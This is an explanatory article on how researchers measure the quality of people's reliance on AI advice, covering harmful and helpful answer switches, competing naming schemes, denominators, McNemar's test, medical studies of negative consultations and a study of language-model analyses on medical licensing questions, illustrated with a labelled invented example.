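# Measuring the Quality of People's Reliance on AI: Harmful Switches, AI-Induced Harm and Regret

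## What is recorded for each decision, and why accuracy is not enough

Reliance on AI is how a person uses an AI system's advice when the decision is still theirs, whether they follow it or overrule it. A radiologist reads a knee scan, sees a program's diagnosis and signs a report. A loan officer sees a predicted default and grants the loan anyway. Both the advice and the person are sometimes wrong, so using the advice well means following it in some cases and not in others. Researchers in human–computer interaction and medical informatics have developed a set of measures for how well people do this. Most are simple ratios, but it is difficult to decide what goes into them, and different groups use the same names for different things.

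Almost all of these measures use four facts about each decision: the person's *first answer*, given before seeing the AI's answer; the AI's answer; the person's *final answer*, given after seeing the AI's answer; and the correct answer. The correct answer has to come from a source other than the person or the AI, such as a later biopsy or a test set with known answers. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies personal and moral advice, where there may be no single correct answer and therefore no fourth fact to record.

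To collect all four, researchers usually follow a *two-step protocol* in which they record a first answer, show the AI's answer, then record a final answer. The design comes from older work on human advice, in which the decision-maker is called the "judge" and the other person the "advisor". Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it with hotel reviews in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Each of 200 people read 16 reviews, some genuine and some made up by crowd-workers, so the researchers knew which were fake. Participants judged each review from its text alone and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, far below its usual 86%, so that they had plenty of wrong advice to study.

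The first answer can look like a formality, but without it nobody can say whether the AI changed anything. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compared four studies in which clinicians answered both before and after seeing an AI's advice. In one, 12 radiologists looked for knee injuries in 120 MRI scans. In another, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays. The final answers matched the AI's in 71% of the MRI decisions and 72% of the X-ray decisions, so on agreement alone the AI seems to have swayed both groups equally. But the radiologists had changed their answer in only 6% of decisions, and the orthopaedists in 24%. Nearly all of the radiologists' agreement with the AI was there before they saw its answer. (The X-ray figures rest on 84 decisions, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.)

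Recording a person's own answer before showing them the AI's has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the case and the AI's answer together and have the person decide once. They point out that many workplaces never ask for an independent human decision first. Recording a first guess may also anchor people to it and make them less willing to change their minds. Both objections are fair, but with only one answer per case, researchers can't tell whether the AI caused a mistake that matches its wrong answer or the person would have made it anyway. Most researchers have decided they need to know this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found a design with two or more steps in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

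### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Some studies treat following the AI's advice as a "behavioural" measure of trust, but most recent authors distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues, drawing on a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See, define trust roughly as the belief that an agent will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you are vulnerable. A customer who distrusts a bank's adviser may still follow the advice after concluding that it is the best option available, while a customer who generally trusts the adviser may reject a particular piece of advice as wrong.

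Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance from the recorded answers. Schemmer and colleagues, for example, measured trust by having people rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" on a seven-point scale. Trust and reliance are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's self-reported reliance on an AI system and their tendency to follow its recommendations was 0.425, so the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. *From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) describes workplaces where people who report low trust still follow the AI under time pressure or because their organisation expects it, and people who report high trust ignore it in critical cases. A high trust score is therefore weak evidence that people follow the advice, and even weaker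 evidence that they follow it in the right cases.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is correct and overruling it when it is not. This standard may be impossible to meet. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic AI errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to spot, from random ones, which have none. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow whichever party is more accurate on average. They mention an older example of a machine that is right 99% of the time and a person who is right half the time. Always following the machine is sensible, yet about one case in a hundred will be recorded as following bad advice. So a poor score on a case-by-case standard may come from a careless person or from errors that nobody could have caught, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

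### Eight patterns, three sets of names

Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, so there are eight possible patterns. Researchers have three competing sets of names for these patterns. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) put them side by side, and Raees and Papangelis later did the same.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
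|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | (no name) | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | (no name) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
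| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | (no name) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | (no name) | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance if the AI was wrong and as under-reliance if the AI was right. It counts every right final answer as appropriate reliance. The first answer does not affect the classification.

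The appropriateness view belongs to Schemmer and colleagues, who name only the four patterns in which the person and the AI start out on opposite sides. When all three answers coincide, they argue, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. And when someone abandons an answer that the AI has just confirmed, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the word for it at all. (They would call some of these cases collaboration.)

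*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dominance view, in which "dominance" means the influence, good or bad, that an AI system can have on human judgment. Every pattern has a name built from a few terms. "Beneficial" and "detrimental" refer only to whether the final answer is right. "Over-reliance" means that the person gave up their own answer for the AI's, and "self-reliance" means that they kept their own. "Under-reliance" means that they abandoned an answer that they and the AI had shared.

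The views differ most on the top row of the table, where the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision are all wrong. Under the traditional view this is over-reliance, even though the person had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. Casolin and colleagues regard this as the main problem with the traditional view, because it cannot separate real reliance on the AI from an outcome that might have occurred without it. The appropriateness view excludes the case. Campagner and colleagues, who include several of the dominance view's originators, list it as detrimental, but later in the same paper they count it towards appropriate reliance if the person's confidence fell after seeing the AI's answer. They reason that the answer had some effect even though it did not change the person's mind. That seems generous, because the recorded decision is still wrong, although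 doubt about it has some value if it leads to a second opinion.

When a person starts out wrong and adopts the AI's correct answer, all three views count this as a success, but it is called a kind of over-reliance in the dominance view's vocabulary. The meaning of over-reliance can also vary within a single paper. In Raees and Papangelis's table, traditional over-reliance includes cases where both the person and the AI were wrong from the start, but the formula for over-reliance in their appendix counts only cases where a right first answer turned wrong.

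Campagner and colleagues also attach a likely bias to each pattern, such as automation bias when someone abandons a right first answer for a wrong AI answer. These labels are best read as hypotheses, because the four facts show that a doctor moved from right to wrong but not why. She may have deferred without thinking, or been torn between two diagnoses and given some weight to a system that is usually right.

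The table also treats all wrong answers as the same. This doesn't matter for yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer. With three or more options, the person and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree, so "wrong, wrong, wrong" may include cases where the person switched from one wrong answer to another.

### An invented example of 1,000 cases

The following numbers are invented. A person answers 1,000 yes/no questions under the two-step protocol.

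| Before the final answer | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI right | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Person wrong, AI right | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Person wrong, AI wrong | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 220 |

People do sometimes drop an answer that the AI has just confirmed, as in the two entries of 10. Among the radiologists with the knee scans, about half of the changed answers ended in disagreement with the AI.

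The number of times this person over-relied depends on the definition. Under the traditional view it is 130, made up of 40 cases in which the person switched from a right first answer to a wrong AI answer and 90 in which both were wrong and the final answer was too. Under the appropriateness view, only the 40 count. Under the dominance view, 160 cases count, including 120 in which the person replaced a wrong answer with the AI's correct one. Readers therefore learn little from a paper's figure for "over-reliance" unless the paper states which patterns it includes.

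Accuracy avoids the quarrel over names, which is part of its appeal. It is the number of right answers divided by the number of cases:

- Person alone (first answers): (600 + 100) / 1,000 = 70%
- AI alone: (600 + 200) / 1,000 = 80%
- Team (final answers): (590 + 60 + 120 + 10) / 1,000 = 78%

The team is 8 points more accurate than the person alone but 2 points less accurate than the AI alone, so the person would have done better by copying the AI every time. The team therefore lacks *complementary performance*, meaning higher accuracy than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Schemmer and colleagues use this as the test of whether reliance was appropriate with respect to performance, and this person's reliance fails it.

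The 8-point gain, though, is a net figure. With the AI's help or without it, 130 wrong first answers ended up right (120 + 10) and 50 right first answers ended up wrong (40 + 10), a net gain of 80 cases in 1,000. A person who corrected 80 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones would also have reached 78%, as would one who corrected 280 and spoiled 200. Their accuracy would be the same, but they would be very different readers of scans. For Schemmer and colleagues, the difference is partly ethical, because it matters a great deal whether an AI convinced someone of a wrong answer or that person could not have solved the case alone either.

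The AI's own accuracy is even less informative about this, because it would be 80% whether the person followed every answer or none. Lee makes the point about health care, where several studies have found users changing correct judgments to incorrect ones after seeing AI advice. Standard scores for a model depend only on its outputs, so they don't count these errors, and a system can score very well in testing but still cause harm once people use it.

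Schoeffer and colleagues worked out how loosely accuracy and reliance can be related in the simpler setting where the person answers only once. Suppose an AI gives ten yes/no recommendations, seven of them correct, and the person follows seven and overrules three. If the three overruled are the three wrong ones, every final decision is right. If all three were correct, only four final decisions are right. Depending on which three the person overrules, following seven recommendations can produce a final accuracy of 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. Conversely, over many cases with an AI that is right 70% of the time, a final accuracy of 70% is compatible with following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations.

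They apply this to a hypothetical trial of two kinds of explanation. At first, people follow half of the AI's recommendations, cannot tell good ones from bad, and are right 50% of the time. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%. With the first, people follow 30% of the recommendations. They reject all of the wrong advice, but also more than half of the good advice. With the second, they follow 90% of the recommendations and catch none of the AI's mistakes.

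## Harmful switches: right answers changed to wrong ones

If the first answer is recorded, a researcher can split a change in accuracy into harmful and helpful switches. A *harmful switch* changes a right first answer to a wrong final answer, and a *helpful switch* changes a wrong first answer to a right final answer. The invented example has 50 harmful switches and 130 helpful ones.

Lee gives formulas for both, under the names ChangedToWrong and ChangedToRight, and divides each count by the number of all cases:

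- Harmful switch rate = (right first answer, wrong final answer) / all cases = 50 / 1,000 = 5%
- Helpful switch rate = (wrong first answer, right final answer) / all cases = 130 / 1,000 = 13%

Neither formula includes the AI's answer, so someone who changes a right answer to a wrong one while the AI agrees with the right one adds as much to the harmful rate as someone who follows wrong advice. Lee lists the same two quantities again among the safety measures, as "AI-harm" and "AI-help". The new names imply that the AI caused the switch, which the formulas cannot establish.

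### One gain, many harm rates

The gain in accuracy always equals the helpful rate minus the harmful rate. To see why, take the cases that the person got right both times. There are 650 of them in the example (590 + 60), so their share, the joint accuracy J, is 65%. Every right first answer either stayed right or became a harmful switch. Every right final answer either was right from the start or came from a helpful switch. So:

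- Person's accuracy = J + harmful rate = 65% + 5% = 70%
- Team accuracy = J + helpful rate = 65% + 13% = 78%

Subtract the first line from the second and J cancels, leaving 13% − 5% = 8 points.

Because J cancels, the two accuracies only set limits on the harmful rate. If accuracy is 70% before and 78% after, the harmful rate could be anything from 0% to 22%. It would be 22% if the person had initially been right on every question they ended up getting wrong. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from online workers who took multiple-choice questions alone and then again with a chatbot's help. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, but even with this very large gain, the harmful rate could be anything from 0% to 17.6%.

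Adding the two lines is useful too. The sum of the accuracies contains J twice, and taking it away leaves the harmful and helpful rates together. On a yes/no question every change of answer is either harmful or helpful, so this is also the total switch rate:

70% + 78% − 2 × 65% = 18%

Kong and colleagues derive this expression from a mathematical model of a worker who weighs her own evidence against the AI's. The "correlation neglect" in their title is the mistake of treating two overlapping bodies of evidence as independent. In the model, J depends on the accuracy of the worker's unaided and aided judgments and on how strongly the two correlate. If the two judgments in the invented example were independent, J would be 70% × 78% = 54.6%, and the person would switch in 38.8% of cases. If she never gave up a right answer, J would be 70% and she would switch in only 8% of cases.

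Kong and colleagues treat the switch rate as a description of behaviour, not as something to maximise or minimise. That seems right, since the rate counts good and bad switches equally. Raees and Papangelis went further and excluded from their review any study that measured only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching.

Still, the total switch rate is useful when a paper reports it alongside the two accuracies. For yes/no questions, the harmful switch rate is half the difference between the total switch rate and the accuracy gain. With a switch rate of 18% and a gain of 8%, it is (18% − 8%) / 2 = 5%. This formula fails with three or more options, because a switch from one wrong answer to another is neither harmful nor helpful. Kong and colleagues' data come from four-option questions, but they score answers only as right or wrong, so their count leaves out these switches.

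### Four denominators

The 5% above is a share of all cases. Other denominators are just as defensible and give very different percentages for the same behaviour.

| Harmful switches | Divided by | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 cases | 5.0% | How much harmful switching adds to the overall error count |
| 50 | 700 right first answers | 7.1% | How often someone who starts out right ends up wrong |
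| 40 | 300 disagreements between person and AI | 13.3% | How often a disagreement ends with the loss of a right answer |
| 40 | 100 cases where only the person was right | 40.0% | How often wrong advice defeats a right answer |

A hospital that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect needs harmful switches as a share of all cases, but that share depends heavily on how good the AI is. Suppose a better AI is wrong in only 50 of the 700 cases that the person gets right, and the person still gives way to wrong advice 40% of the time and drops a shared right answer one time in 60. The harmful rate falls from 5% to about 3.1%, although the person is just as easy to mislead. The person's skill matters too. A novice who is right in 20% of cases cannot have a harmful rate above 20%, however easily the AI misleads him.

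Dividing by the number of right first answers removes that ceiling, but the 7.1% still combines two very different situations. The person changed a right answer to a wrong one in 40 of the 100 cases where the AI contradicted her, and in 10 of the 600 where it agreed with her.

The share of disagreements leaves out the cases where person and AI agreed, which makes effects look bigger. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for choosing between the worker's answer and GPT-4o's, and it beat the workers' real choices by 5.9 percentage points on disagreements and by 2.6 points over all cases. Both figures are for the same improvement, and they differ because person and AI disagreed in fewer than half the cases. As a measure of harm, the share of disagreements also counts cases where no harmful switch was possible because the person was already wrong, as she was in 200 of the example's 300 disagreements.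 An AI that corrected more of her mistakes would lower the 13.3% without making her any better at resisting bad advice.

The 40% measures only that resistance. Schemmer and colleagues report its complement, the 60% of right answers that the person kept, as relative self-reliance. But the 40% is based on the fewest cases, here 100 out of 1,000.

Lee's formulas use all cases, and so do most of the medical studies below. Some papers use none of these denominators, because they report only net changes. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a radiography study, has a "decision switching" table that gives accuracy after the AI's feedback minus accuracy before it. The change was +13.4 points when the AI was right and −4.8 when it was wrong (−9.6 among students). Splitting the results by whether the AI was right is better than reporting a single gain, but each entry is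 still a helpful rate minus a harmful rate. The same calculation in the invented example gives −15 points when the AI is wrong (10 helpful switches minus 40 harmful ones, over 200 cases). This understates the harmful rate, because the person changed a right answer to a wrong one in 20% of those cases.

### Switches away from an answer the AI shared

In ten of the 50 harmful switches, the AI had just confirmed the person's right answer. These switches are hard to classify because they have several possible causes. The person may have clicked the wrong button, had second thoughts unrelated to the AI, distrusted the AI so much that its agreement made them doubt their answer, or been put off by something in its explanation.

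Lee's formula includes the ten, and the measures built on disagreements exclude them. Either choice is acceptable, but a paper should state which it made, since the ten are a fifth of all the harmful switches here. Reporting them separately is better still, because they roughly show how often people abandon a right answer without any contrary advice, which in this example is 10 times in 600, or 1.7%. If that rate were close to the rate at which people give in to wrong advice, it would be hard to blame the advice for the harmful switches.

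### McNemar's test

Could the 8-point gain be luck? The usual tool for this is a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 820 cases in which the person was right both times or wrong both times and uses only the 180 switches. If the AI made no difference to accuracy, a switch would be as likely to be harmful as helpful, and the 180 should split into roughly 90 and 90. The test statistic measures the departure from an even split:

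(130 − 50)² / (130 + 50) = 35.6

By chance alone, the value exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty and exceeds 35 far less than one time in a million. When there are only a few switches, researchers use an exact version of the test and compute how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Kong and colleagues use the exact version of the test on a different pair of answers, the workers' final answers and those of the AI alone. With GPT-4o, only the worker's final answer was right in 51 cases and only the AI's was right in 89, a split that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). The workers would therefore have got more answers right by copying GPT-4o. With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the counts were 74 and 66, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.55).

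A significant result reflects the balance between helpful and harmful switches, not the number of harmful ones. With 280 helpful and 200 harmful switches, the statistic would be 13.3, still far beyond what chance explains, even though the person would have changed 200 right answers to wrong ones.

The test also assumes that the switches are independent, and they usually aren't when one person contributes many cases. In the invented example, one person answered all 1,000 questions, so the result shows that her gain wasn't due to chance, but not whether other people would gain. If 50 people had answered 20 questions each, most of the switches might have come from a few people who copy the AI on everything. The 180 switches would then carry much less information than 180 independent ones, and the p-value would be too small. The problem is worst in clinical studies with few readers and many images,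 such as the one with 12 radiologists and 120 knee scans.

One remedy is to draw random samples of people instead of cases, keeping each person's answers together, and measure how much the result varies between samples. Kong and colleagues did this with their 315 workers. The 95% interval for their estimate of how much weight workers gave the AI widened only a little, from 0.246–0.322 to 0.241–0.332. One would expect a small effect with about seven answers per worker. But their McNemar p-values still treat every pair of answers as independent.

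### Negative consultations

Medical informatics researchers were counting these switches long before language models existed. They called them *negative consultations*, cases where a doctor consults a computer system and comes away with a worse answer. The idea goes back at least to a 1999 trial of diagnostic software by Charles Friedman and colleagues. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* reports, without naming the study, that clinicians dropped their own correct decision and followed wrong advice from a diagnostic system in 6% of cases. That figure very likely comes from the 1999 trial. It includes only switches where the advice was wrong, so it corresponds to the 40 switches (4% of all cases) in the invented example, not the 50.

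In another early study, of search engines, Westbrook, Coiera and Gosling (2005) tested 75 clinicians in New South Wales, 44 doctors and 31 clinical nurse consultants, who had an average of 17 years' experience. *Clinician Search Behaviors May Be Influenced by Search Engine Design* reports that they had 80 minutes in a university computer laboratory to answer questions on eight clinical scenarios. One question was whether the evidence supports putting drainage tubes into the eardrums of a child with normal hearing, which it does not. The clinicians' answers improved significantly after they used an online retrieval system, and the differences between groups seen in their unaided answers disappeared. In a small proportion of cases, though, using the system led to errors.

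McKibbon and Fridsma found almost no improvement in a much smaller study. According to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions*, 23 physicians answered 46 clinical questions between them, using whatever sources they liked and taking an average of 13 minutes per question. They had 18 right before searching and 19 right afterwards. *Net Improvement of Correct Answers to Therapy Questions After PubMed Searches* (2013) adds that 11% of the answers went from right to wrong. That is five answers, so by the gain identity there must have been six helpful switches to produce the net gain of one. McNemar's test on six against five would find no effect, even though the physicians had changed five of their 18 right answers, more than a quarter, to wrong ones.

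The 2013 paper also cites two studies by Hersh and colleagues of Medline, a database of medical research, with right-to-wrong rates of 4.5% and 10.5%. In another study, 33 emergency-department residents became far more confident after searching Google, and gave more right answers but also slightly more wrong ones. Both numbers can rise only if some residents had no answer at first, and sorting answers into just right and wrong leaves those cases out. A study that lets people say "don't know" needs a third category, or its harmful and helpful rates will not account for the whole gain.

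These figures are weak evidence that search engines mislead doctors about as often as diagnostic programs do, because the tasks differ and the samples are small. A search engine also returns documents instead of an answer, so researchers can't sort the switches by whether the advice was right. The only usable rates are therefore harmful switches as a share of all cases and as a share of right first answers.

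Later work often calls this problem automation bias. One example is *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012), a doctoral thesis on how often the problem occurs in prescribing and what makes it more or less likely. The older term, "negative consultation", has the advantage of describing only what happened to the answer, whereas "automation bias" also gives a reason for it.

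### Language-model analyses of medical exam questions

Language models fall between a diagnostic program and a search engine, because they usually give an answer with several paragraphs of argument. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined whether the argument itself can mislead people. They use *rhetorical misalignment* to mean wording that leads people to worse decisions than a rational reader would make from the same information.

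The study used 363 text-only multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise in the country. The 162 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, reported medical training or clinical experience. Each answered about six questions. For each question, they chose an option, stated their confidence level, read an analysis that one of eight language models had written in advance, and could then revise their answer and confidence level. They then saw the correct answer and explained any change they had made.

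Over 939 trials, participants' accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. The models' own answers were right in 65.0% of trials, so participants would have scored higher by always copying them. Participants' confidence rose in 35.9% of trials and fell in 5.1%. The paper's abstract calls the participants clinicians, but the researchers relied on people's own reports of their training, and the 45.7% starting score is a reason for caution in applying the results to practising doctors.

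The rates below are shares of all trials, as in Lee's formulas. The last column is the share of trials in which people switched from one wrong answer to another, which equals the share of changed answers minus the harmful and helpful rates.

| Model that wrote the analysis | Model's accuracy | Changed answers | Helpful | Harmful | Wrong to another wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 2.4% | 9.8% |
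| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.5% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 7.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1% | 18.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 50.0% | 30.9% | 15.1% | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 50.6% | 19.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | 5.7% |

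The shortcut for yes/no questions is unreliable here, as the last column shows. For GPT-5.1, it would give a harmful rate of (37.8% − 23.2%) / 2 = 7.3%, three times the true rate.

The paper's headline harmful switch rate of 2.81% is the simple average of the eight models' rates. It looks small partly because more than half of the first answers were already wrong, so they could not change from right to wrong. Among right first answers, the rate is roughly 6%.

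The ranking of models by harm deserves little weight. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.4% probably represents 2 harmful switches in 82 trials, a total that also fits its percentages for helpful switches (21) and changed answers (31). The highest rate, 6.6% for one of the small Tülu models, fits 10 in 152. With so few harmful switches, the difference could easily be due to chance. The stronger models' advantage in helpful switches is easier to believe because those rates are based on more switches.

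Cheng and colleagues also split the results by whether the model was right. Participants changed 10.3% of their right first answers to wrong ones when the model was wrong, and 5.6% when it was right. The corresponding figures in the invented example are 40% and 1.7%. Harmful switches were therefore less common after wrong advice than one might expect, but surprisingly common after right advice. Participants also made helpful switches even when the model was wrong, correcting 17.4% of their wrong first answers (32 cases).

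One possible reason is that readers could not always tell what the model's answer was. For a question about a feverish boy back from summer camp, the options were five viruses. The analysis by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct restated the boy's symptoms and history, then listed four possible diagnoses, such as viral pharyngitis and conjunctivitis, none of which were among the options. A participant could have read this as support for almost any option. Another possible reason is guessing, since someone who abandons a wrong answer and picks at random from the other four will be right a quarter of the time. The study had no group that answered twice without seeing an analysis, so we can't tell how much of the switching would have happened anyway.

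The researchers favour a third explanation, the wording. Their evidence from people is the participants' written reasons, which they sorted by type of bias. One participant rightly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem, then changed the answer because the analysis mentioned possible undiagnosed hearing loss. The researchers class this as loss aversion, giving too much weight to a possible bad outcome. The most common label was authority bias, deferring to the AI as an expert source, which they applied to 58.9% of coded cases.

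These labels describe people's reasons for changing their answers. Without a comparison between the wording behind harmful switches and the wording behind helpful ones, they do not show that any feature of the wording predicted harm. It is also hard to call it a bias when people who are right less than half the time defer to a model that is right 87% of the time. Participants gave their reasons after seeing the correct answer, so those who had just learned of a mistake had a motive to blame the text.

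Cheng and colleagues used a simulation to separate the effect of wording from the effect of facts. Each model wrote its analysis from the same pool of neutrally phrased claims, in which "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome", for example, became "consistent with". DeepSeek-V3.1 then read every analysis in two roles, once with instructions to reason by the rules of probability and once with instructions to reason with a list of human biases. With analyses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the "rational" reader got 80.1% of the questions right and the "biased" reader 74.0%. The gap almost disappeared with GPT-5.1 (92.3% against 91.9%), and with Gemini-2.5-Pro the biased reader did slightly better.

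The researchers conclude that language alone can affect decisions, at least with small models, but the simulation supports this only weakly. The rational reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model had written the analysis, so the texts must have differed in substance as well as tone. In a separate check, the biased reader showed the bias in question at a rate of 0.91 when the wording was neutral and 0.92 to 0.94 when the researchers had written the text to provoke it. The reader was biased because it had been instructed to be, and the wording made little difference. A direct test would give two groups of people the same facts in different words and compare their harmful switch rates.

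## Accepting wrong AI answers and rejecting right ones

Switch rates start from what the person thought first. Another common approach starts from the AI's answer and asks how often people end up agreeing with it when it is wrong and when it is right. Lee calls the two rates accept-on-wrong and accept-on-correct:

- Acceptance of wrong AI answers = (AI wrong, final answer matches it) / (AI wrong) = 130 / 200 = 65%
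- Acceptance of right AI answers = (AI right, final answer matches it) / (AI right) = 710 / 800 = 88.75%

The person in the invented example therefore rejected 35% of the AI's wrong answers and 11.25% of its right ones. Neither formula uses the person's first answer, so a hospital can calculate both rates even if its doctors see the AI's answer from the start.

Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the *reliance slope*, here 23.75 percentage points. Someone who copies the AI on every question accepts 100% of both its right and its wrong answers, so their slope is 0. The slope is 100 for someone who accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Lee treats a higher slope as a sign of better calibration, meaning that people follow the AI more when it is right than when it is wrong.

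### Being misled or making the same mistake

In 90 of the 130 acceptances of wrong answers, the person had already given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. She switched to the AI's wrong answer in only 40. The 65% therefore includes both cases where the AI misled her and cases where she had already made the same error. Training people to question the AI might help with the 40, but reducing the 90 would take a more knowledgeable person or a better AI. Even if she had ignored the AI completely, she would have "accepted" 100 of its 200 wrong answers, or 50%, because she was wrong on those questions too.

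The same overlap also inflates the other rate. The person accepted the AI's right answer in 88.75% of 800 cases, but in 600 of those she already had the right answer. In the 200 cases where she needed correcting, she rejected the AI's answer 80 times.

The slope can also fall when advice improves accuracy. The person's first answers, given before she saw any advice, matched 75% of the AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, a slope of 25 points. After she saw the advice, her accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, but the slope fell to 23.75 points. By this measure, she was better calibrated before she saw the advice.

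This happens because, on yes/no questions, the slope equals accuracy when the AI is right plus accuracy when it is wrong, minus 100%. People can score well just by knowing the answers. If an expert never reads the AI's advice and is right 90% of the time, both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, their slope is 80 points. So the slope is a poor guide to calibration unless the people being compared are about equally good at the task without AI.

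### Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance

Schemmer and colleagues remove the overlap by dropping every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first. That leaves 300 of the 1,000 cases, which they divide by who was right:

- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) = (person right, AI wrong, final answer right) / (person right, AI wrong) = 60 / 100 = 60%
- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) = (person wrong, AI right, final answer right) / (person wrong, AI right) = 120 / 200 = 60%

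They call the pair the "appropriateness of reliance" and plot it as a point on a square. The ideal is 100% on both, which they doubt anyone will reach in practice.

A person can easily score 100% on either number alone without using any judgment, as the first two rows below show. All four rows use the same 1,000 questions.

| Behaviour | RSR | RAIR | Reliance slope | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
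| Keeps every first answer | 100% | 0% | 25 points | 70% |
| Follows the AI every time | 0% | 100% | 0 points | 80% |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 50% | 50% | 12.5 points | 75% |
| The person in the example | 60% | 60% | 23.75 points | 78% |

In the first three rows, RSR and RAIR add up to 100%. The same is true of any policy that follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, such as following it in a random 30% of disagreements. The sum is therefore a quick test of whether people can tell good advice from bad. The person in the example scores 120%, because she followed the AI in 60% of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its advice in 60% of those where it was wrong.

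Being able to tell the difference is still not enough for complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues work out when the team beats the AI, assuming that nobody changes an answer the AI shares. The right answers that the person saves from wrong advice must outnumber the corrections that she refuses:

RSR × (person right, AI wrong) > (1 − RAIR) × (person wrong, AI right)

In the example, the left side is 60 and the right side is 80, so the team gets 20 fewer cases right than the AI. With the same RSR, the person would need a RAIR above 70% for the team to beat the AI.

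### Do explanations help?

Schemmer and colleagues used the two measures to test whether explaining the AI's answers improves reliance. They randomly assigned the participants in their hotel-review study to two groups. One group saw only the AI's verdict on each review. The other also saw the words that had most influenced the verdict, with highlighting that showed how strongly each word counted and in which direction. Everyone practised on two reviews with feedback and earned 12 cents for each correct decision in the main task. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was. After one participant was excluded, the groups had 100 and 99 members.

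| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.59% | 38.87% |
| RSR | 71.87% | 69.45% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.50% | 53.85% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.94% | 56.30% |

The rise in RAIR was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the small fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). The researchers conclude that explanations reduced under-reliance and didn't just make people follow the AI more often, which would also have lowered RSR significantly.

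The second conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Based on the reported test, the change in RSR could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. RSR could therefore have fallen by as much as the 9 points that RAIR gained, so these two results cannot rule out that people followed the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The accuracy figures are better evidence. Accuracy fell by 1.56 points after advice in the first group and rose by 2.45 points in the second, a significant difference (p = 0.02). The AI was right on exactly half the reviews, so people who were already right slightly more than half the time could not have become more accurate by following it indiscriminately.

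The first group's results also show why RSR needs to be read alongside RAIR. These participants kept their own answer in 71.87% of cases when they were right and the AI was wrong (the RSR), and in about 70% when they were wrong and the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues take the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two similar rates look much more like a habit of sticking with the first answer. Such a habit would not be surprising on a task where people barely beat chance. The researchers suggest that answering before seeing the advice may have anchored people and kept RAIR low.

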